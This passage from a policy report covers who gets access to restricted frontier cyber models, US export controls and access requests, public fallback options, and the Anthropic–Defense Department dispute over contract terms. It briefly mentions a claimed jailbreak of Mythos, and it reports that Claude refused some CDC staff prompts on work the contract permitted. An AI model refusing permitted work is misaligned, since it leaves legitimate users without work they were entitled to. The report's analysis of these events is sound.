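OpenAI also supplies the models through security companies and consultancies. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 of these partners, including Accenture, IBM, KPMG and Cloudflare. The partners can use Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for specialised tasks such as simulated attacks. A county hospital could hire a partner to test its network and receive a list of flaws and advice on fixing them, but only the partner would have access to the model. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* adds that the company's engineers help partners build and check their products.

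OpenAI therefore doesn't have to assess every hospital itself. But the hospital has to pay the contractor, and all 16 named partners are companies. Anthropic took a similar approach in August, when it began putting Mythos 5 into other companies' security products. It argued that a user who receives only a repair or an alert is much less dangerous than one who can instruct the model directly.

### Who was missing

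Nobody outside Anthropic and the US government can say how many of the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing by June were public-interest bodies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new ones. The Linux Foundation is the only non-profit among the 11 named launch partners. Press reports have identified three more public-interest bodies: the National Security Agency, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites the *Financial Times* for NATO and ENISA.

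These four make up 2 per cent of the total, but the true share is higher because the June group included unnamed non-profits that maintain widely used code. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that some of the few Indian recipients were government bodies. But most of the other publicly named recipients are companies, including Okta, Samsung, SK Hynix and SK Telecom, which are listed in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations*, and the British telecoms company BT, which confirmed its membership to Computer Weekly.

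The June expansion reportedly included Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. TechCrunch, quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, called them "countries friendly to the U.S." None is in Africa or Latin America, and only India is not a high-income country. The list is incomplete, and Anthropic said it intended to expand much further, but there is no sign that poorer countries got much of the early access.

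The first round also neglected operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes such as pumping water. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling 'annoyance' at exclusion from Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026) reports that suppliers of this technology complained during meetings about being left out. One person familiar with the discussions said that the people choosing partners "weren't thinking in those terms". Mussington argued in May that the programme "protects the protected" and left small water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives and regional hospitals unserved.

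The June expansion addressed part of this complaint by adding water, power and healthcare. But a test based on 100 million people still favours very large organisations. A utility that supplies water to 40,000 people would never qualify alone, although 2,500 utilities of that size would together serve 100 million. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's sewer systems are surprisingly vulnerable to cyber attacks* points out that an AI agent can attack many small targets that would not be worth a human attacker's time. Anthropic's estimate of the harm from one attack on one organisation could therefore leave out the harm from a campaign against hundreds of utilities.

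Choosing vendors is a sensible partial answer. If the 2,500 utilities all use the same pump controller, its manufacturer can find a flaw once and send everyone the fix. But each utility must still install it, and Nextgov/FCW notes that operators often can't shut down old equipment for the installation. The manufacturer also can't find a password that one utility has left unchanged for ten years. Small operators need staff as much as they need a model. In September the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, brought together volunteers for the Fragile Foundations Sprint, a 100-day effort to help these operators.

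### The proposal for Responsible Advanced Access

The policy programme Aspen Digital published a proposal to take decisions about early access away from individual developers. Its four authors, Vaibhav Garg, Elizabeth Chernow, Jayati Dev and Noopur Davis, all work for Comcast, an American cable and internet company. They call the proposal Responsible Advanced Access and model it on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the software's maker time to fix it.

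Before coordinated disclosure became common, some researchers published software flaws immediately and some companies denied that the flaws existed. The first coordination centre opened at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, and shared rules and formal standards followed. Garg and colleagues think early access to AI models needs similar public rules, though not necessarily a new law or licence.

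They first argue that private selection will leave gaps because no company knows enough about every sector's technology. The neglect of operational technology in Glasswing's first round fits this well. They also argue that unexplained choices distort competition and create mistrust, because an excluded company can't tell whether the developer rejected it for its risk, its relevance or its connections. Finally, they worry that developers may release capabilities faster than defenders can absorb them. The backlog of repairs supports this, although it might have been worse if Anthropic had given everyone access at once.

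Comcast has an interest in who gets access. Anthropic at first underrepresented the communications sector, among others, and rules that favour critical infrastructure would probably favour a large internet provider. Two of the authors also hold posts on the communications industry's coordinating council, and the proposal names such councils as possible organisers. The proposal's questions are still useful, and they can be applied to Glasswing as a real case.

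### The five questions applied to Glasswing

The answers for October come mainly from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the guide for applicants.

| Question in the proposal | Glasswing from April to September 2026 | After the change in October |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible? | Organisations with critical software; in June, most could affect more than 100 million people if attacked | Anyone may apply; Anthropic considers the applicant's work, identity, security, legal environment and customers |
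| What must participants do? | Use the model for defence, meet security requirements and share lessons where they can | Follow Anthropic's usage policy, security controls and data-retention rules; get approval before using the model for customers |
| How does access grow? | About 50 organisations, then about 200, then security products | Three tiers, with stricter requirements for deeper access |
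| Who convenes and coordinates? | Anthropic, in discussion with partners and the US government | Anthropic; the US government takes part in reviews for the top tier |
| Who defines the rules? | Anthropic | Anthropic, which may narrow or withdraw access |

Glasswing does best in how it expands access. It started with the makers of widely used software and then added infrastructure operators, which is close to the phased approach that Garg and colleagues recommend. Its handling of eligibility was weak in April but has improved a good deal. A hospital can now see what Anthropic considers, apply without knowing anyone there, and expect a decision or a request for more information within about seven business days. But it can't see how Anthropic weighs the factors or how many hospitals have already been granted access.

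Participants' duties are fairly clear, though stricter about security than about sharing what they learn. Glasswing falls well short of the proposal on coordination and rule-making. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run such work, but six months later Anthropic was still writing the rules and deciding on applications, with the US government involved at the top. The guide lists reasons for refusal but describes no appeal process. It also doesn't specify the penalty for each kind of misuse, which the proposal would require.

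Garg and colleagues also ask about cost, because repairs are expensive for infrastructure operators. Anthropic's credits pay for running the model, but a utility still has to pay the engineer who replaces a faulty controller.

### The case for letting the developer choose

The developer's best argument for choosing partners itself is speed. Anthropic went from about 50 partners to about 200 in eight weeks. Coordinated disclosure took many years to become a formal standard, but Anthropic expected competitors to catch up within a year. If governments, companies and charities had spent the spring negotiating criteria for access, Firefox and other widely used software would have gone unpatched for longer.

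Anthropic has good reason to withhold some information. Naming a small utility that has just scanned its systems could help attackers find flaws the utility hasn't repaired yet. But Anthropic could publish the number of recipients in each sector and country without exposing any of them. Garg and colleagues point out that the rules can be public while the technical details stay secret.

In April, Anthropic knew its model better than any outsider did, and in May it judged that no company had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It is therefore qualified to decide how dangerous the model is and what security a recipient needs. But knowing the model doesn't help Anthropic judge which pump controller matters most to rural water utilities, as the complaints about the first round showed.

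Anthropic denied that it kept the list short because of a shortage of computing power. "Compute is not a constraint," a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Developers also have commercial reasons to favour some users. Axios observed in June that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI limit dangerous capabilities while still making money from them, at a time when both companies were considering stock-market listings.

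The essay *Glasswing exposed a governance gap* argues that no private company has the legitimacy to decide who may use a restricted model, however good its intentions. A developer that favours democracies must judge which states are democratic, what to do about an ally that is becoming less so, and whom to supply when two groups claim to be the government. Even under a simpler rule, such as serving credible defenders first, the developer must decide who is credible. An American company may think of the firms that protect American consumers, while someone in a smaller country may trust their own government's cybersecurity agency more.

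The essay is right that these decisions are political. But an American regulator would have national loyalties too, so moving the decision to Washington would do little for a hospital in Kenya. An international body might be fairer, but governments have not even agreed on a fund for ordinary AI capacity.

### Other ways to choose

The easiest improvement is for developers to publish their criteria, which Anthropic has begun to do. It could also explain how it weighs small organisations that share the same weakness, and report how many applications it accepts and refuses in each sector. Identity checks and limits on use protect against impostors better than vague rules do, even if impostors could tailor their applications to published criteria.

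Sector bodies could nominate recipients. Mussington proposes that the federal agencies responsible for protecting each type of infrastructure help small operators join Glasswing. Such an agency could identify the utilities at greatest risk and nominate one shared security team to run the model for, say, fifty of them. The developer would then check one team instead of fifty, and the utilities would not each need their own specialist. Outside the United States, national cybersecurity agencies could do the same.

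But nominators need staff and independence. The US government had spent the previous year cutting resources at CISA, the natural coordinator, according to Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026). An industry council might be quicker but could favour its largest members. A sensible compromise would be to let several bodies nominate, publish the number of places each receives, and accept direct applications from anyone they overlook.

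Both developers now sell limited outputs, which leaves them fewer decisions to make about who may use the model itself. A hospital that receives only a list of repairs doesn't need the same vetting as one that can direct the model. Since August, Anthropic's enterprise customers have been able to use Claude Security to scan their code with Mythos 5. But the product scans only code that the customer owns, and a small utility seldom owns the code in its pump controllers. To help such a utility, a developer still has to give access to the manufacturer or to a contractor with permission to test the equipment.

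An appeals process would help applicants that the developer has misjudged. Suppose Anthropic refuses a regional hospital because it can't verify the hospital's security team. The hospital could submit confirmation from its health ministry, and a reviewer who had no part in the first decision could answer within ten working days. The reviewer might be someone outside the company who can see the confidential details but not publish them. Appeals would cost little compared with $100 million in credits, and Anthropic would learn from them where its criteria were failing. At the top tier, though, Anthropic alone could not promise to reverse a refusal, because it reviews every new applicant there with the US government.

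## Government control over access, and what a public body can fall back on

A developer can provide access only while its own government lets it supply the customer. Between June and October 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to two models, asked OpenAI to limit the launch of another model to a short list of customers, and asked both companies to withhold unreleased models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It later reversed or relaxed each measure. A contract with the developer would have offered little protection, because a company will rarely defy its own government for a foreign customer.

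| Date in 2026 | What the US government did | Legal basis | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Set up early review of powerful models | Presidential order, voluntary for developers | Officials may see a model up to 30 days before other early users |
| 12 June | Required a licence for foreign use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export Control Reform Act and export regulations | Anthropic switched off both models for everyone |
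| 26 June | Exempted selected users of Mythos 5 | Second letter from the Commerce Department | Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back |
| 26 June | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | A request, which OpenAI accepted | About 20 customers could use it at first |
| 30 June | Withdrew the licence requirement | Third letter from the Commerce Department | Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July |
| July | Launched the Gold Eagle programme | Apparently the June order | Officials reportedly began approving lists of partners |
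| September | Asked developers to hold models back from Britain | A request | AISI lost early access |
| October | Dropped that request | None needed | AISI regained early access |

### The June order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Besides the classified hacking test and the early look for officials, the order lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. It also directs federal agencies to help rural hospitals, local utilities and state authorities obtain security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

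Trump cited no particular statute, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models. It also gives no one a right to enforce in court, so a rural hospital that gets no help cannot sue under it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order provides no new money, which leaves it unclear who would pay for the tools.

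### How Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, both released only days earlier. The rule applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night and left its other models running.

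An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed to have jailbroken Mythos by getting round its safeguards. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials had already failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release. They wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which they thought might take a few weeks.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the trick was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could find without any trick. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who reviewed an analysis of the underlying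 research, also found no risk beyond those posed by other public models. Anthropic had a product to defend, and Stamos works for an AI security company, but the government gave the public no evidence to check their account against.

Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. That would also help a foreign hospital, since a public process would at least give it some warning.

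The US government treated allies no better. Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, all of them American, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The more heavily safeguarded Fable 5 remained unavailable until he lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

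### Whether using a model abroad counts as an export

The directive depended on treating use of a model as an export. If that theory is right, every foreign university that sends a question to an American API receives an export, and the Commerce Department could require a licence for it.

Lutnick's letter cited two legal powers. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the department may set temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. But the letter covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes this as unprecedented.

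The department had also taken the opposite view of similar services in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, when it decided that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

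For foreigners inside the United States, the question is whether a developer "releases" the technology when its model answers their questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a release stretches the word a long way, because the user never sees the weights, design or code. The government's best reply is that foreign rivals could copy the model by distillation. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

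Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, which restored the service but did not settle whether they were lawful. An order based on a weak legal theory can still stop supply while its legality is unresolved. Anthropic thought the directive was wrong but obeyed it within hours, because disobedience carried penalties and a court challenge would have taken much longer than a customer could wait.

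### OpenAI's short list

On 26 June, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 to roughly 20 customers at the government's request, without being ordered to do so. O'Brien describes the customers as approved by the Trump administration, whereas OpenAI wrote that it had told the government who was participating, which is much weaker than asking permission to serve them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer.

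In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making the arrangement "the long-term default", arguing that it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including security teams and partners abroad. It accepted a short delay as the quickest way to a general release while it worked with officials on a repeatable procedure. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

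OpenAI had a commercial reason to object, because it loses revenue when it cannot sell a new model. Its argument is still sound for public bodies outside the United States, which have little chance of getting on a list of 20.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's consent was not really voluntary, because the government had just shut down Anthropic's models. The shutdown probably influenced OpenAI, but it can't be the whole explanation. A source told Axios, in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before the directive.

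### Gold Eagle

In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme in which government and industry find and repair software flaws together. It appears to be the clearinghouse the June order called for. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that Gold Eagle would also give the White House control over who gets new models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had largely chosen the members of Glasswing and Daybreak themselves.

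| | The White House's account | The account of CNBC's sources |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" | The administration dictates which companies and bodies get the latest models |
| Testing and meetings | Voluntary | Not described |
| Lists of partners | The government does not approve releases | Future rollouts need explicit government approval of the partners |
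| Who gave the account | An unnamed official, referring to the June order | Two unnamed people familiar with the matter |

The sources were few and anonymous, but their account fits the events of June better than the White House's does. Lutnick had exempted a named group of Mythos users, and OpenAI had launched with a list that officials had seen in advance. The White House's account may be literally true, since no law makes a developer join. But a developer that refuses risks getting a letter from the department like the one Anthropic got.

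Critics objected most to the lack of published rules. "No law. No process. No oversight," said Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bill to regulate AI. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), the administration completed its framework for reviewing models on 1 August and told a handful of companies three days later that it would not publish the framework. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked for its release (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

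Government selection has advantages, because officials know about threats that no company can see and voters can remove a government. Neither advantage helps a hospital that wants to apply but cannot find out what "trusted" means. In October the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the title still had no public criteria. It proposed that NIST, the federal standards agency, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A regional blood service could then apply on the basis of its work, without needing contacts in Washington.

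### How Britain's testers lost access and regained it

AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model went on sale. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which relays a Politico report, the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models.

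Anthropic restricted AISI's access to a model called Mythos 5.1. It was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model to the institute (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credits the reversal to lobbying by Britain's AI minister and adds that it also restored access to unreleased Google DeepMind models. The White House did not immediately comment.

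AISI was about as well placed as a foreign body can be. It belongs to a close ally, employs specialists the developers find useful, and has a minister to argue for it. It still lost access because of a request that, as far as the public record shows, had no statutory basis. A university in Nairobi would have had none of those advantages in trying to regain access.

### What dependence means in December 2026

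By early December the successors to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale, so most foreign bodies could use a leading American model as ordinary customers. The US government keeps its influence over the most restricted models and over who gets early access to new ones. The powers that Lutnick used in June also remain in force.

Suppose the network of twelve hospitals is in the Netherlands and had moved its 5,000 daily summaries to Fable 5 by 12 June. On Friday evening the model would have become unavailable, with no warning and no date for its return. The hospitals' best immediate option would have been to switch to an older Anthropic model, which still worked, or a rival American one. Either would have kept the summaries going but left the network exposed to a wider order covering all advanced American models.

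A copy in a Dutch government data centre might have kept running. But the licence requirement covered re-export and transfer as well as export, so the supplier would have needed permission to install a replacement. A national cloud therefore protects better against a sudden shutdown than against losing access to new versions.

For a university, an interruption can spoil research as well as delay it. A team comparing a model's answers over several months can't finish the experiment with a different model. The directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so a visiting German researcher in a Boston laboratory would have needed a licence even if Anthropic had been able to keep the model available to Americans.

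A ministry's security team has the most to lose because it needs the models that governments are keenest to control. It must also consider the risk of coercion that Dennis and colleagues described. The accounts of the European and British episodes don't suggest that Washington asked for anything in return, but Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes frontier models, chips and infrastructure as new instruments of American influence.

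One aim of US AI strategy is to have the rest of the world adopt American systems. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) argues that the directive undermined this aim by strengthening the case for "AI sovereignty", meaning national control over the AI a country uses. This risk to its own strategy is a reason to expect restraint from Washington, though it did not prevent the directive.

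### What could replace an American model

Five fallbacks have been prominent in the debate, and only two of them supply a model today.

| Fallback | Cost | Capability | Status | Who could still cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Usually free to download; tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars a year to run | The best are about four months behind the best closed models | Available | Nobody, once a body has its own copy |
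| Apertus, a Swiss public model | Free to download; fairly cheap to run | More than a year behind leading open models at its release | Available since September 2025 | Nobody, once a body has its own copy |
| Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI | $400 million committed at its launch | Pays for data and tools, not a frontier model | Launched in February 2025 | Its donors |
| Multinational developer (Abecassis and colleagues) | $20.6 billion for the cluster | Near the frontier if it succeeded | Proposal | Its member states and chip suppliers |
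| Allied partnership (Belfield) | Similar to a leading developer's costs | At the frontier, if American developers joined | Proposal | The United States, unless members held the weights |

### Open-weight models

The hospital network would pay somewhat more to run an open-weight model than to use a closed one through an API. The costs below are hypothetical but use real prices. Suppose each summary takes 20,000 tokens of patient records as input and produces 500 tokens of text. The largest version of GPT-5.6 launched at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, the network would pay $575 a day, or about $210,000 a year.

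An open model that takes up a terabyte would fit on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 per chip per hour, the rate behind Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the chips would cost about $280,000 a year. Running its own model would therefore cost this network perhaps a third more in computing, plus several engineers' salaries. Twelve hospitals could afford that together, but a single clinic probably could not.

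In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. According to CNBC, the model had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat American frontier models on at least one independent test. giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks* reports that American officials planned to review only closed models before release, so the process would not delay open ones.

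Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, which worries some ministries. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), thinks they will be an attractive backup for some applications because users can run them "with relatively little risk". Running a model locally keeps patient records away from China, but it doesn't remove political bias or hidden faults from the model, so a ministry should test it on its own tasks first. Beijing can't recall a copy that has already been downloaded, but it could stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models, just as Washington could discourage American companies from publishing theirs.

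### Apertus

Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the open-weight model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. Unlike most companies that release open-weight models, they also published the training data and methods, so a university can check what the model learned from. Anyone may use it commercially.

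By a rough calculation, the chip time to train the larger version cost about $10 million, about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations for this version. If an H100 achieves about a third of its top speed, that is roughly five million chip-hours, priced here at $2 an hour.

Apertus performed well for its cost. In the builders' own tests of general knowledge and language, the larger version roughly matched a model of the same size that Meta had published in July 2024. But Apertus was weaker at mathematics and programming than the leading models of the time, and the field has advanced considerably since. A canton could use it to translate a notice into Romansh or sort letters by subject, but a security team could not use it as a substitute for Mythos.

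Apertus is also fairly cheap to run. The larger version fits on two H100s, which would cost about $35,000 a year to rent. A small public body could afford that, or share the cost with neighbouring bodies.

### Current AI

The French government, foundations and companies including Google launched Current AI at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It is closer to a public-private partnership in form, but it funds the inputs to public-interest AI and does not supply a finished frontier model.

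The $400 million is less than the estimated cost of training Grok 4 once. Even the full $2.5 billion would come to $500 million a year, under half of what Abecassis and colleagues projected for a single leading training run in 2026. It therefore makes sense for Current AI to concentrate on open data and tools, where a few million dollars can pay for language recordings that no company would collect. These could improve an open-weight model that a ministry already holds. In an emergency like that of 12 June, the fund itself could not give the ministry anything to switch to.

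Google, a leading developer, provides some of the fund's money. This gives Google some influence over the fund, but not the power to withdraw data the fund has already published.

### The Oxford blueprint for a multinational developer

The most direct answer to the problem is the Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, in which a group of countries outside the two AI superpowers would build and own advanced models together. No foreign government could then stop the member countries from using models they partly owned.

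The expense would be far greater than for Apertus. Ten equal partners would each pay about $2.1 billion for the $20.6 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues projected for 2028. If three left, each remaining partner's share would rise to $2.9 billion. The partners would also have to pay for staff, failed experiments and, a couple of years later, a larger cluster. Few finance ministries would commit to that without knowing whether the first model would be any good.

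The project would start behind companies that have years of experience and much more revenue. It would probably have to buy American chips, so the US government could slow it by restricting exports. Chips already installed would keep working. The partners would gain security against a shutdown, but their developer could take years to get close to the frontier.

The events of June made the political case much stronger. "Europe wants to be in the position to make its own choices," said Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology. But heads of government at the G7 summit that month knew they could not rely on homegrown models alone, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The blueprint is still a proposal, and a government that starts paying for it now will need another source of frontier AI in the meantime.

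### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield compares several institutions for governing AI and proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together through a public-private partnership. He argues that this could be safer and more legitimate than a project led by large companies or a single state. It would also avoid the blueprint's hardest problem, because the countries and companies with most of the chips and skilled staff would be part of the project.

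The allies could distribute the finished model in two ways. The first is to keep the weights at one heavily guarded site and let each member use the model through an API. This costs less to protect, and the partnership could stop misuse quickly. But if the site were in the United States, a Dutch hospital would be in much the same position as on 12 June, except that the Dutch government would take part in any discussion about switching the model off.

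The other way is to give every member state a copy of the weights. The Netherlands could then run its copy in a national data centre even after a dispute with the US government. But the partnership would have to protect a dozen sites to the same standard. American officials who would not let British testers see an unreleased model in September would probably not agree to send the weights to a dozen countries.

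No treaty or budget supports the idea. Its closest practical counterpart is the "trusted partners" scheme that G7 governments discussed in June, which would give certain countries access to the most capable models. The scheme would be useful to its members, but Chatham House warns that it would add to fears of a widening gap between countries with and without access.

### Whether public ownership is better than partnership

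Supporters of public AI argue that a publicly owned model will always be available, that anyone can inspect it, and that its builders can serve people whom companies ignore. Sceptics reply that a government that builds its own model gains independence but ends up with a weaker model. Apertus supports much of the first argument, and it also supports the sceptics' objection.

How much the weakness matters depends on the work. Suppose, again hypothetically, that 2 per cent of the hospital network's summaries need correction with a closed frontier model and 3 per cent with an open one. That makes 50 extra corrections a day. At five minutes each, doctors would spend about 1,500 extra hours a year. If the network used the closed model and lost it for 18 days, doctors would have to write 90,000 summaries by hand, which would take 15,000 hours at ten minutes each. On these figures, using the weaker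 model all the time saves doctors time only if an 18-day shutdown happens more than once in ten years.

The network can do better than either choice by using the closed model every day and keeping an open one tested and ready. An 18-day shutdown would then add about 75 hours of corrections. Renting 16 chips for those days would cost about $14,000, if other customers had not already taken them. A cautious network would reserve the chips in advance and practise switching models once or twice a year, because an untried backup is likely to fail when it is needed.

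The sceptics' argument therefore holds for building a frontier model, but less well for owning a copy of one. Most of the independence comes from having the weights, and a public body can have them without a public laboratory to train them. Public money is better spent on what companies leave out, such as languages with few speakers and training data that outsiders can inspect. This spending also preserves the ability to train models, which would matter a great deal if companies stopped publishing their weights.

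Partnership is still the better choice for bodies that need the newest model, as some security teams do. AISI has even less choice, because its job is to examine particular American models before their release. Swiss or Chinese open-weight models can't substitute for these, so AISI will continue to depend on the developers and the US government.

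## Contract terms on use, data and research

Although no contract could have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June, in ordinary use the contract determines what staff may ask a model to do, who can read their requests, and what they can take with them when the service ends.

### Permitted uses

Developers publish usage policies that list what customers agree not to do with a model. A model's training and filters can also block requests that the contract allows. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

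A public health agency has good reasons to ask a model about subjects that the developer would restrict for the general public. The agency's contract should therefore list the tasks it needs and require the developer to adjust any safeguard that blocks them, since the model may otherwise refuse tasks that the contract permits.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The biggest dispute over permitted use concerned military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial ones and allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of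 Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

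Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts.

| Sanction | Whom it affected | Court ruling | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Claude | All federal agencies | San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August | Blocked |
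| Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic | Military contractors, even in their civilian work | Same ruling | Blocked |
| Designation under a defence procurement law | Suppliers to national security systems | Same ruling | Struck down |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Suppliers to the department's covered purchases | Washington appeals court ruled for the department on 25 September | In force |

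The two courts viewed the same events very differently. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, had written the memorandum of 2 March in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. Two days later he emailed the company about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

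Lin also examined whether Anthropic could interfere with a military operation, as Michael had alleged. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not see the department's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. The department then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but the department's own staff and cloud providers test each new version before approving it.

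The Washington court decided a narrower question about the 2018 law. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read the law's definition of a supply chain risk as not requiring a hostile motive, so it was enough to look at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a supplier could become a risk by openly enforcing a restriction in its contract. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case.

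On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as unresolved in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) calls a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small basis for a forecast. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal Lin's ruling too. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its sensitive purchases, while civilian agencies can buy it at a discount through GSA.

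### Who should decide what is a permitted use

The government's case is about accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can restrict the armed forces, but neither chose Anthropic's directors. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits, which a commander under attack might not have time to do.

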